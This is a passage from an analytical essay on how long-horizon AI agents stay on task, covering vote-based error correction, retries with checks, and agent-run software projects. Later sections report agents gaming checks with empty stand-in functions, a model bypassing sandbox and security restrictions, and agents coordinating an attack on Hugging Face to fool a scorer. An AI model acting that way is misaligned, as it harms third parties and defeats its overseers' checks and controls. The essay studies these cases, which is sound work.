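Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that the votes are independent, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. If it contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the other way round. The new series ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, and its probability is p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The first series is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the odds that the right answer wins are:

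(p / (1 − p))^k to 1

With 99% accuracy the odds are 99^k to 1. This is what they mean for the whole puzzle:

| Lead needed | Wrong moves expected in the whole run | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 107 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more votes and makes success nearly certain where failure was likely. Each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds that the winning answer is right by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In the real run, GPT-4.1 mini got about one short answer in a thousand wrong, which is why a lead of three was enough.

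Voting depends on splitting the task first, because two calls that each produced 100 moves would agree only if all 100 matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at 99% accuracy per move and with the same required vote lead, the whole task would cost about 2.7 times as much with calls of 100 moves as with calls of one move. With calls of 1,000 moves, it would cost about 23,000 times as much.

### When the votes share a mistake

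The calculation fails if a mistake in one vote makes the same mistake more likely in the next. To test for this, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. The true rate of double failures could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would be some 300 moves in the full puzzle.

The full run did contain a few such moves. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, and the two wrong answers competing with the right one came from the same misreading. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and the model mistook the first disk listed for the top one.

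The main defence against votes that are wrong on the same move is to discard suspect answers. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong about one time in ten when its answer ran past roughly 700 tokens, and badly formatted answers often came from reasoning that had gone in circles. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves in the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when the software accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, and fewer when it discarded both kinds of answer. They also suggest rewording the prompt between votes and mixing different models.

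Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that voting becomes unreliable on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping at fewer than 200 moves. A row of red checkers and a row of blue ones swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour. As with MAKER, the prompt supplied the method and each call made one move. OpenAI's o4-mini, voting until one answer led by three votes, solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side (143 moves) but only 16% with 12 (168 moves).

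A few hard moves caused the collapse. On these, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a checker while copying out a long run of identical ones. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If each vote has a 45% chance of going to the right answer and otherwise goes to the same wrong one, the right answer wins 35% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and 12% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

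Pushkin and Abbé did better by asking for several moves at once. When the first votes on a move disagreed, their software asked the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and counted the votes for the disputed move. This solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers a side but used four to five times as many tokens as plain voting. The smallest possible step is therefore not always best. The hard moves also differed between models, so a vote among several models might get them right.

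Voting also has to cover whatever carries the task's state from one step to the next. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had one copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the "driver", compute an MD5 code, a kind of fingerprint of a text, through 196 dependent calls. The driver had to carry four large numbers from call to call while other copies did the arithmetic. Three-way voting fixed most of the arithmetic errors, and the remaining failures came mainly from the driver miscopying a number. In a simpler version with exact arithmetic tools, the driver got 21 of 34 completed runs right on one hosting service, while another 71 runs, including some abandoned trial runs, never produced a code. MAKER avoids this weakness because its calls vote on the new positions as well as on the move.

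### A long task with no surprises

No single model call in MAKER lasted long enough to pursue the finished tower, so length alone doesn't require a persistent agent, even when every step depends on the one before. This counts against any version of Soares's argument that rests on the number of steps. But his argument is about tasks that involve surprises, and the Tower of Hanoi has none. The researchers also supplied the method, so the system didn't have to work one out.

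Solving the puzzle this way involved little steering. Twenty disks can sit on three pegs in 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, legal arrangements. The method in the prompt leads to the finished tower from only the 1,048,576 arrangements on its own route. From any other arrangement, it either loops or builds the tower on the wrong peg. If someone moved a disk at move 500,000, the system wouldn't detect the change, because the next call would receive the positions that the previous call wrote down. Even if the software checked the board and reported the change, following the method perfectly would almost certainly fail, while a person who understands the puzzle can solve it from any arrangement.

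MAKER did overcome one kind of obstacle, its own mistakes. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, its three million calls must have included a few thousand wrong answers, and the software's voting rule rejected them all. By Soares's definition, the whole system wanted to finish the tower, but only with respect to this narrow range of obstacles. This wanting came from the voting rule and the supplied method, both of which an engineer can read.

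Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit in this because each call receives so little information that developers can easily audit and restrict it, and separate calls have fewer chances to collude. The approach is close to Drexler's recommendation of bounded tasks, but makes the tasks as small as possible.

### Systems that do their own splitting

Meyerson and colleagues also built a more general version of MAKER that divides the task automatically. Some model calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and others vote on the proposals. The software then splits each half in the same way, down to a fixed depth. Further calls solve the smallest problems, and the system votes on each combined answer on the way back up.

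The researchers tried this on long multiplication, which is hard for language models without tools. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. These experiments, which they call preliminary, show that a model can find the steps as well as carry them out. But a multiplication problem doesn't change during the work, so a good initial division into steps stays good.

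Everyday requests are less orderly, and *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a scaffold that breaks them into ordered lists of subtasks. The scaffold gives the model a local objective for each subtask and keeps the original request as the overall aim that every subtask must serve. As with the state-tracking controller that Cai and colleagues built, the final goal is stored in the software.

*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles surprises by replanning only the subtask in which they occur. A supervisor divides the job into linked sub-goals, and a planner and an executor work on one sub-goal at a time. The system outperformed strong alternatives on three benchmarks, including one on planning trips, and used up to 82% fewer tokens. This approach suits surprises confined to one subtask, but the two date formats in the billing records would appear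 in invoices from several years. Each year's subtask might then create its own fix, because the planner would lack the information that one converter could serve them all.

Voting has had mixed results on websites, where pages don't always respond as expected. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had gpt-oss-120b propose several next actions at each step and carry out the most popular. On a set of 165 tasks that take around ten steps each, ten votes raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, for nearly ten times the tokens. On 300 tasks that use real websites and take about 17 steps, more votes made things worse:

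| Votes per step | Success on real websites |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% |
| 5 | 20.2% |
| 10 | 17.9% |
| 20 | 15.1% |

Lee and colleagues ran the real-website tasks only once per setting and used another model to judge success, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall of 7.5 points across 300 tasks is probably more than luck. They suspect that the votes split among actions that were worded differently but meant much the same. Using another model call to choose among five proposals worked better than counting votes, with 27.4% success. That call could compare the proposals with what was on the page.

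More basically, votes may not help with surprises because twenty calls that see the same page all lack the same information. If an invoice is dated 03/04/2021 and nothing on it shows which number is the month, a large majority for April is no better than a guess. An agent has to open a related record to find out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) supports this. Its agents completed substantially more tasks after they had explored a site and written one new plan, even though the new plans looked less like the ones people write.

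### Retries and the check that chooses among them

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. When a model usually fails, software can instead let it retry until a result passes a check. If a model succeeds at a job 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. With a perfect check, a system that allows ten attempts would therefore succeed about 97% of the time.

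Now suppose the check accepts all the good work but also 10% of the bad. Of 100 attempts, it accepts the 30 good ones and 7 of the 70 bad ones, so about 81% of accepted results are right. Extra attempts don't improve this figure, because every accepted result comes from the same mixture. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, with a fixed model and a fixed check, more retries make the system less likely to run out of attempts but don't change the accuracy of accepted results.

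This matters most when the task has many steps and the system keeps each accepted result for the next one. If 81% of accepted results are right, the chance that 20 in a row are right is about 1.5%. For N steps and a tolerable chance of failure δ, Liu and colleagues show that retries can guarantee success only if the share of accepted results that are wrong is below:

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

A 95% chance of finishing 200 steps requires a per-step error rate of no more than about 0.026%, or one wrong result in 3,900. If the model succeeds on 30% of attempts, the check could let through only about one bad attempt in 9,000. The formula describes the worst case, in which later steps never repair an earlier error, though in real systems they sometimes do.

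Retrying steps can take relatively few attempts. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a system has 100 steps, allows up to 12 attempts at each, and uses a check that rejects half of the attempts. It needs fewer than 200 attempts on average, and succeeds more than 95% of the time if at most one in 5,000 accepted results is wrong.

The 97% figure holds only if attempts are independent, and real attempts aren't. Liu and colleagues gave models 32 attempts at each of a set of base-7 arithmetic problems. One 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 14% of its first attempts right on six-digit multiplication. With the same 14% chance on every problem, it would have solved 99% of them within 32 attempts. It solved 84%, so some problems were much harder for it than others. Retries can make up for bad luck but not for an ability the model lacks, and a smaller DeepSeek model never solved a multiplication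 with seven or more digits.

A system built on retries steers toward whatever its check accepts. Suppose software copies the billing records ten times, using a separate model call each time, and keeps the first copy that passes. None of the calls needs to steer toward a complete database, because the check determines which copy is kept. If the check compares only totals, a copy with a fake entry can pass.

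Retries also need a state that the software can reset. It can delete a bad copy of a database and start again, but it can't take back 4,000 payment reminders that went to the wrong customers. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail, notes that agents have fewer ways to recover as a run goes on. Without ways to validate actions and roll them back, small errors can grow until they end the run.

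Someone also has to write the check. An engineer who doesn't know about the two date formats might compare only the number of invoices, and because of this oversight all ten attempts would pass with a third of the months wrong. A better check would compare every invoice, including its date, with a printed copy. It would catch the wrong months even if nobody had foreseen them, because it specifies the correct result rather than the ways to get it wrong. Programmers can often write checks like this, and some now run whole software projects on retries and tests. It is much harder to write a check for whether a business strategy is good or a piece of research is sound.

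### When checks overlap

Large systems use many checks, and each covers only part of the work. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses such systems with the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which recover damaged messages. The paper treats a task as a set of linked claims, each correct or incorrect. Some agents judge single claims, and other agents or programs check small groups of claims together.

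The paper's example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with a mistake in step 3. The agents that judge steps 1 and 2 approve them, while those for steps 3 and 4 give no verdict. A joint check on steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 must be correct. A joint check on steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since 1 and 2 are already known to be good, the mistake must be in step 3, although no single agent reported it.

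If the agent for step 2 also gives no verdict, the failed check doesn't show whether step 2 or step 3 is wrong. Another round of messages won't help, because none of the agents has anything new to pass on. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik describe which groups of claims stay unresolved in this way and prove that adding the right overlapping checks resolves the small groups. They also show that a silent agent, a check that returns no result and a lost message are different problems, so a designer can't combine them into one overall error rate.

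The way agents are connected hardly matters when many of them answer the same question independently, as in a vote on one move of the Tower of Hanoi, but it does matter once the parts of a task depend on each other. In the billing migration, a mismatch in yearly totals would identify the faulty month only if the remaining eleven had already passed other checks.

The theory assumes that a check may return no verdict but never approves wrong work, and it doesn't account for mistakes that several agents share. It therefore gives no guarantee for the check that accepts 10% of bad attempts, or for a misreading like the one at move 10,241.

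## Records of agents at work on long real projects

Some large software projects already depend on imperfect checks of this kind. In 2026 two Anthropic employees published accounts of projects in which agents wrote the code and automatic tests were the main check on whether it was good enough. Experimenters usually fix the target and the stopping point in advance, but these accounts record who chose the target, who noticed problems, who decided to continue and what ended the work.

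### Moving Bun into another language

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes. Rust catches many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is describing his employer's product.

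Sumner set the target, a Rust version of Bun that behaved like the original. He could already check this because Bun's tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in. The tests make over a million separate checks on each major operating system.

He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448.

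The work ran as about 50 workflows, which are loops that divide a job among many copies of Claude. In a typical loop, one copy translated a file or fixed an error, two others looked for reasons the result was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once. None of the first full translation worked. Once the agents had sorted out how its parts depended on each other, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors, and a loop divided these among the copies. Later loops did the same with failing tests. Within two days of the first run on Bun's test servers, failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

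Sumner says the reviewers are separate because the Claude that wrote the code "wants the code to get accepted", while the reviewing Claude wants to find faults. Both are the same model, so their different wants come from their instructions and what each has seen. Christiano described this kind of prompted want.

Sumner watched the loops for most of the 11 days and changed them when they went wrong. About two minutes into the first full run, agents started using version-control commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work, so he had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid those commands. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, and agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which met the request as he had worded it. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph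 of justification, and within a few hours agents had stopped writing both the stand-ins and the long comments.

The work ended on 14 May, when every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and made the Rust code the official version. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

The tests still missed some faults that the translation introduced. Sumner counts 19, all since fixed. One arose because an agent put in a temporary number, with a note that a later phase would replace it, and no later phase did. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects exceeded.

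The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet out. This fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code already runs on the Rust version. It is outside evidence that the Rust version works, but we have only Sumner's account of how the work went.

### A C compiler from sixteen agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, left much more to the agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write, from scratch, a compiler for the C language that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux for three families of processor.

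Claude eventually stops and waits for a person if left to itself, so Carlini kept the project running with a few lines of ordinary software that started a new session whenever one ended. Each session had instructions to keep going until the compiler was perfect. The average session lasted less than three hours, even assuming all 16 agents ran day and night, and each new session began with no memory of the one before.

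Agents used shared files to continue the project from one session to the next. They kept notes on progress and failed approaches, and reserved a task by writing a text file so that no other agent would take it. Carlini did not appoint an agent to coordinate the others, and each usually took on the next most obvious problem.

This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because every agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel is a single large job, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the remainder, and further rounds could narrow it down. Agents could then work on different faults at the same time.

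Towards the end, agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this. He put most of his effort into tests and feedback of this kind. He warns that the checks have to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

The project had no defined end, and the agents' loops would have run forever, although one agent accidentally ended its own by shutting down the program that ran it. Progress stalled near the limits of what the model could do. Carlini tried hard to remove several remaining faults, but new fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

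Carlini's specification asked for a compiler with no dependencies. One early stage of starting Linux on a PC allows only 32 kilobytes of code, and the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so the finished compiler calls GCC for that stage. He says that Claude "simply cheats here". Calling GCC makes sense if the goal is a kernel that starts, but it breaks the no-dependencies requirement.

Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers, reviewed the code. Willison reports that Lattner thought it looked more like a competent textbook implementation than an experimental research compiler. Carlini himself says the code is reasonable but well short of what an expert would write.

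### Who did the steering

| | Bun | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the target | Sumner | Carlini |
| Who noticed obstacles in the code | Compiler, tests and reviewing agents | Tests and agents |
| Who noticed obstacles in the way of working | Sumner | Carlini |
| Who decided to go on | Sumner, after a trial of a few days | A loop that never stopped |
| What ended the work | All tests passed and Sumner accepted the result | Progress stalled near the model's limits |

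In both projects the agents got past thousands of obstacles in the code, while a person dealt with the few caused by how the agents worked together. This is close to Greenblatt's picture of a manager redirecting short-sighted employees. It doesn't show that the agents needed a manager, because Sumner stepped in soon after they began to collide, and nobody knows whether they would have sorted it out themselves. Finding out would require repeating the port with nobody watching. The original run would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

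Carlini's project comes closer to a comparison, because he had given the same task to earlier Claude 4 models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any real large project. So restarting an agent indefinitely is not enough without a capable model, though Carlini also kept improving his tests, which may account for some of the gain.

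Both projects were unusually easy to check, because Sumner could compare every file with the original and Carlini had GCC and existing collections of compiler tests. Both men work for the company that makes the model, and they wrote about projects that had largely succeeded. A company would have less reason to publish an account of a $20,000 agent project that produced nothing useful.

### How often people step in on ordinary work

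OpenAI published a broader measurement in September 2026, based on its own researchers' use of coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

This is far from agents finishing a day's work alone. If, hypothetically, agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they would have finished fewer than 30% without help. METR's time horizons come from runs without human help, so we can't compare them directly with OpenAI's success rates.

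A researcher might intervene to correct a mistaken assumption, in which case the person supplied some of the steering. Or the researcher might have a better idea halfway through and ask for something else, which would show only that the agent can change course when told to. OpenAI's count combines these kinds of intervention, though the company concludes that agents still need "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. We also can't tell from the count how many of the tasks would have failed without the help.

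OpenAI's researchers still choose the targets and decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. But by mid-August, the research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so nobody could follow every run from start to finish.

The failures that make people step in are fairly familiar. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists three: an agent loses track of an earlier decision, announces that a half-finished job is done, or drifts from its goal. The first two happened in the Bun project, where nobody replaced the temporary number and the empty functions satisfied the compiler. Neither Sumner nor Carlini reports an agent drifting to another project. Carlini's loop repeated the instructions at the start of every session, which left little time for drift.

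Chen and colleagues also find that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model does. Carlini's results with successive models show that the model can be the limit too, and the survey lists how much each one matters as an open question. Chen and colleagues argue that a single pass or fail result is less informative for longer tasks, so researchers have been adding feedback on individual steps. Sumner's list of compiler errors and Carlini's kernel test provided this kind of feedback. One person sorted the survey's papers, mostly by automatic rules, and the survey under-represents systems described only in blog posts, as both Anthropic projects are.

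### A model that kept trying

In mid-2026, the persistence of an internal OpenAI model caused trouble at the company. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using it, the model often kept trying after it met a restriction in its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it ran. Earlier models would stop and go back to the user.

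In one case, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post the result only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for posting on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries built on the idea.

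The contest instructions called for posting the result publicly, so this case doesn't show that the model had a goal of its own. The model faced conflicting instructions, much like those Menon and colleagues gave their models. But the case does show the model treating a restriction as something to get around.

In another case, while working on a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private answers, and it tried to get them. When a security check blocked it, it found a way around the check. It openly described what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI now examines whole runs as well as single actions.

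OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. The models may have forgotten restrictions because a restriction appears once, at the start, while the objective comes up again with every test result. If so, they broke some restrictions because they forgot them, which is easier to correct than a strong aim that conflicts with the restrictions.

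OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these incidents and added a monitor that can halt a run and alert the user. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since. The evidence for the monitor comes from replaying a small number of past cases, in which it caught considerably more misbehaviour than before. OpenAI published this on 20 July, the day it shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The two events may involve different models, but OpenAI was judging its own safeguards before it knew the full extent of a much larger failure.

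### The Hugging Face incident

As part of that failure, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators, including Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

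In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one named weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which they hadn't intended. The instructions included a warning that any other method would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some, usually those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents joined in, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" and didn't intend to release.

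Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without breaking into anything. As far as METR could tell, submitting it would have earned full marks. But the agents had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how they had got the proof, so they spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't using. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to find answers to particular tasks.

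OpenAI set the task, but the agents noticed the obstacles, decided to continue and assigned each other work. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### The task, the score or something else

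Most of these agents were no longer steering toward the assigned task, since many were confident that it was impossible. Trying to get a passing score explains much more of what they did. The agent that sent so many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its own test. After other agents found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in the attack, though its record ends shortly afterwards. An agent that drops a method that no longer helps is steering in Soares's sense, and this one was steering toward a passing score.

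This fits Christiano's guess that capable systems will tend to want reward. The Bun agents that wrote empty functions did the same thing on a small scale, though in their case a person soon noticed and changed the check.

The score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own tasks, or arranged for information to reach the others after they themselves had submitted and could no longer benefit. One wrote that this would be altruistic. Another planned a risky experiment but cancelled it, reasoning that the danger to its own task outweighed the small chance of a benefit. Some who volunteered believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose.

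An agent that works for a result it won't see has an aim that extends past its own run. People worried about scheming look for such aims, but this one concerned only how one test was scored. It may also be a habit from training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some settings, and agents may have taken requests from others as instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, also reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they tried to falsify the records of their own work, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer.

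Soares predicted that a system good at long tasks would treat restrictions as obstacles. The OpenAI cases support this prediction better than any of the laboratory experiments do. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. At OpenAI, the model built for long tasks pushed against its restrictions where earlier models had stopped, as Soares's correlation predicts.

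The Bun agents also worked for days, and changing an instruction was enough to stop the behaviour Sumner didn't want. But they had a permitted way to finish and reviewers who rejected the shortcuts, whereas many ExploitGym agents had an impossible task and no person to tell. Agents are probably most likely to break a restriction when it blocks their only remaining route to the score. Someone could test this by giving the same model possible and impossible tasks under the same rules and comparing how often it broke the rules on each. The investigation had no such comparison group, because it examined only agents that had used the message board.

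The agents' motives are also uncertain. The investigators inferred them largely from the agents' written reasoning, and the records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the agents were copies of that model, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

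There is much less evidence about shutdown. The agents that stopped together on 12 July seem to have had no warning and so no chance to resist. A few of those still running on 13 July wrote about losing access to Hugging Face and other systems. One considered making itself a new credential but decided to wait. Another guessed that the service was overloaded and also waited. Neither seems to have understood that people were trying to stop it, so these cases don't test Soares's claim about the off switch.
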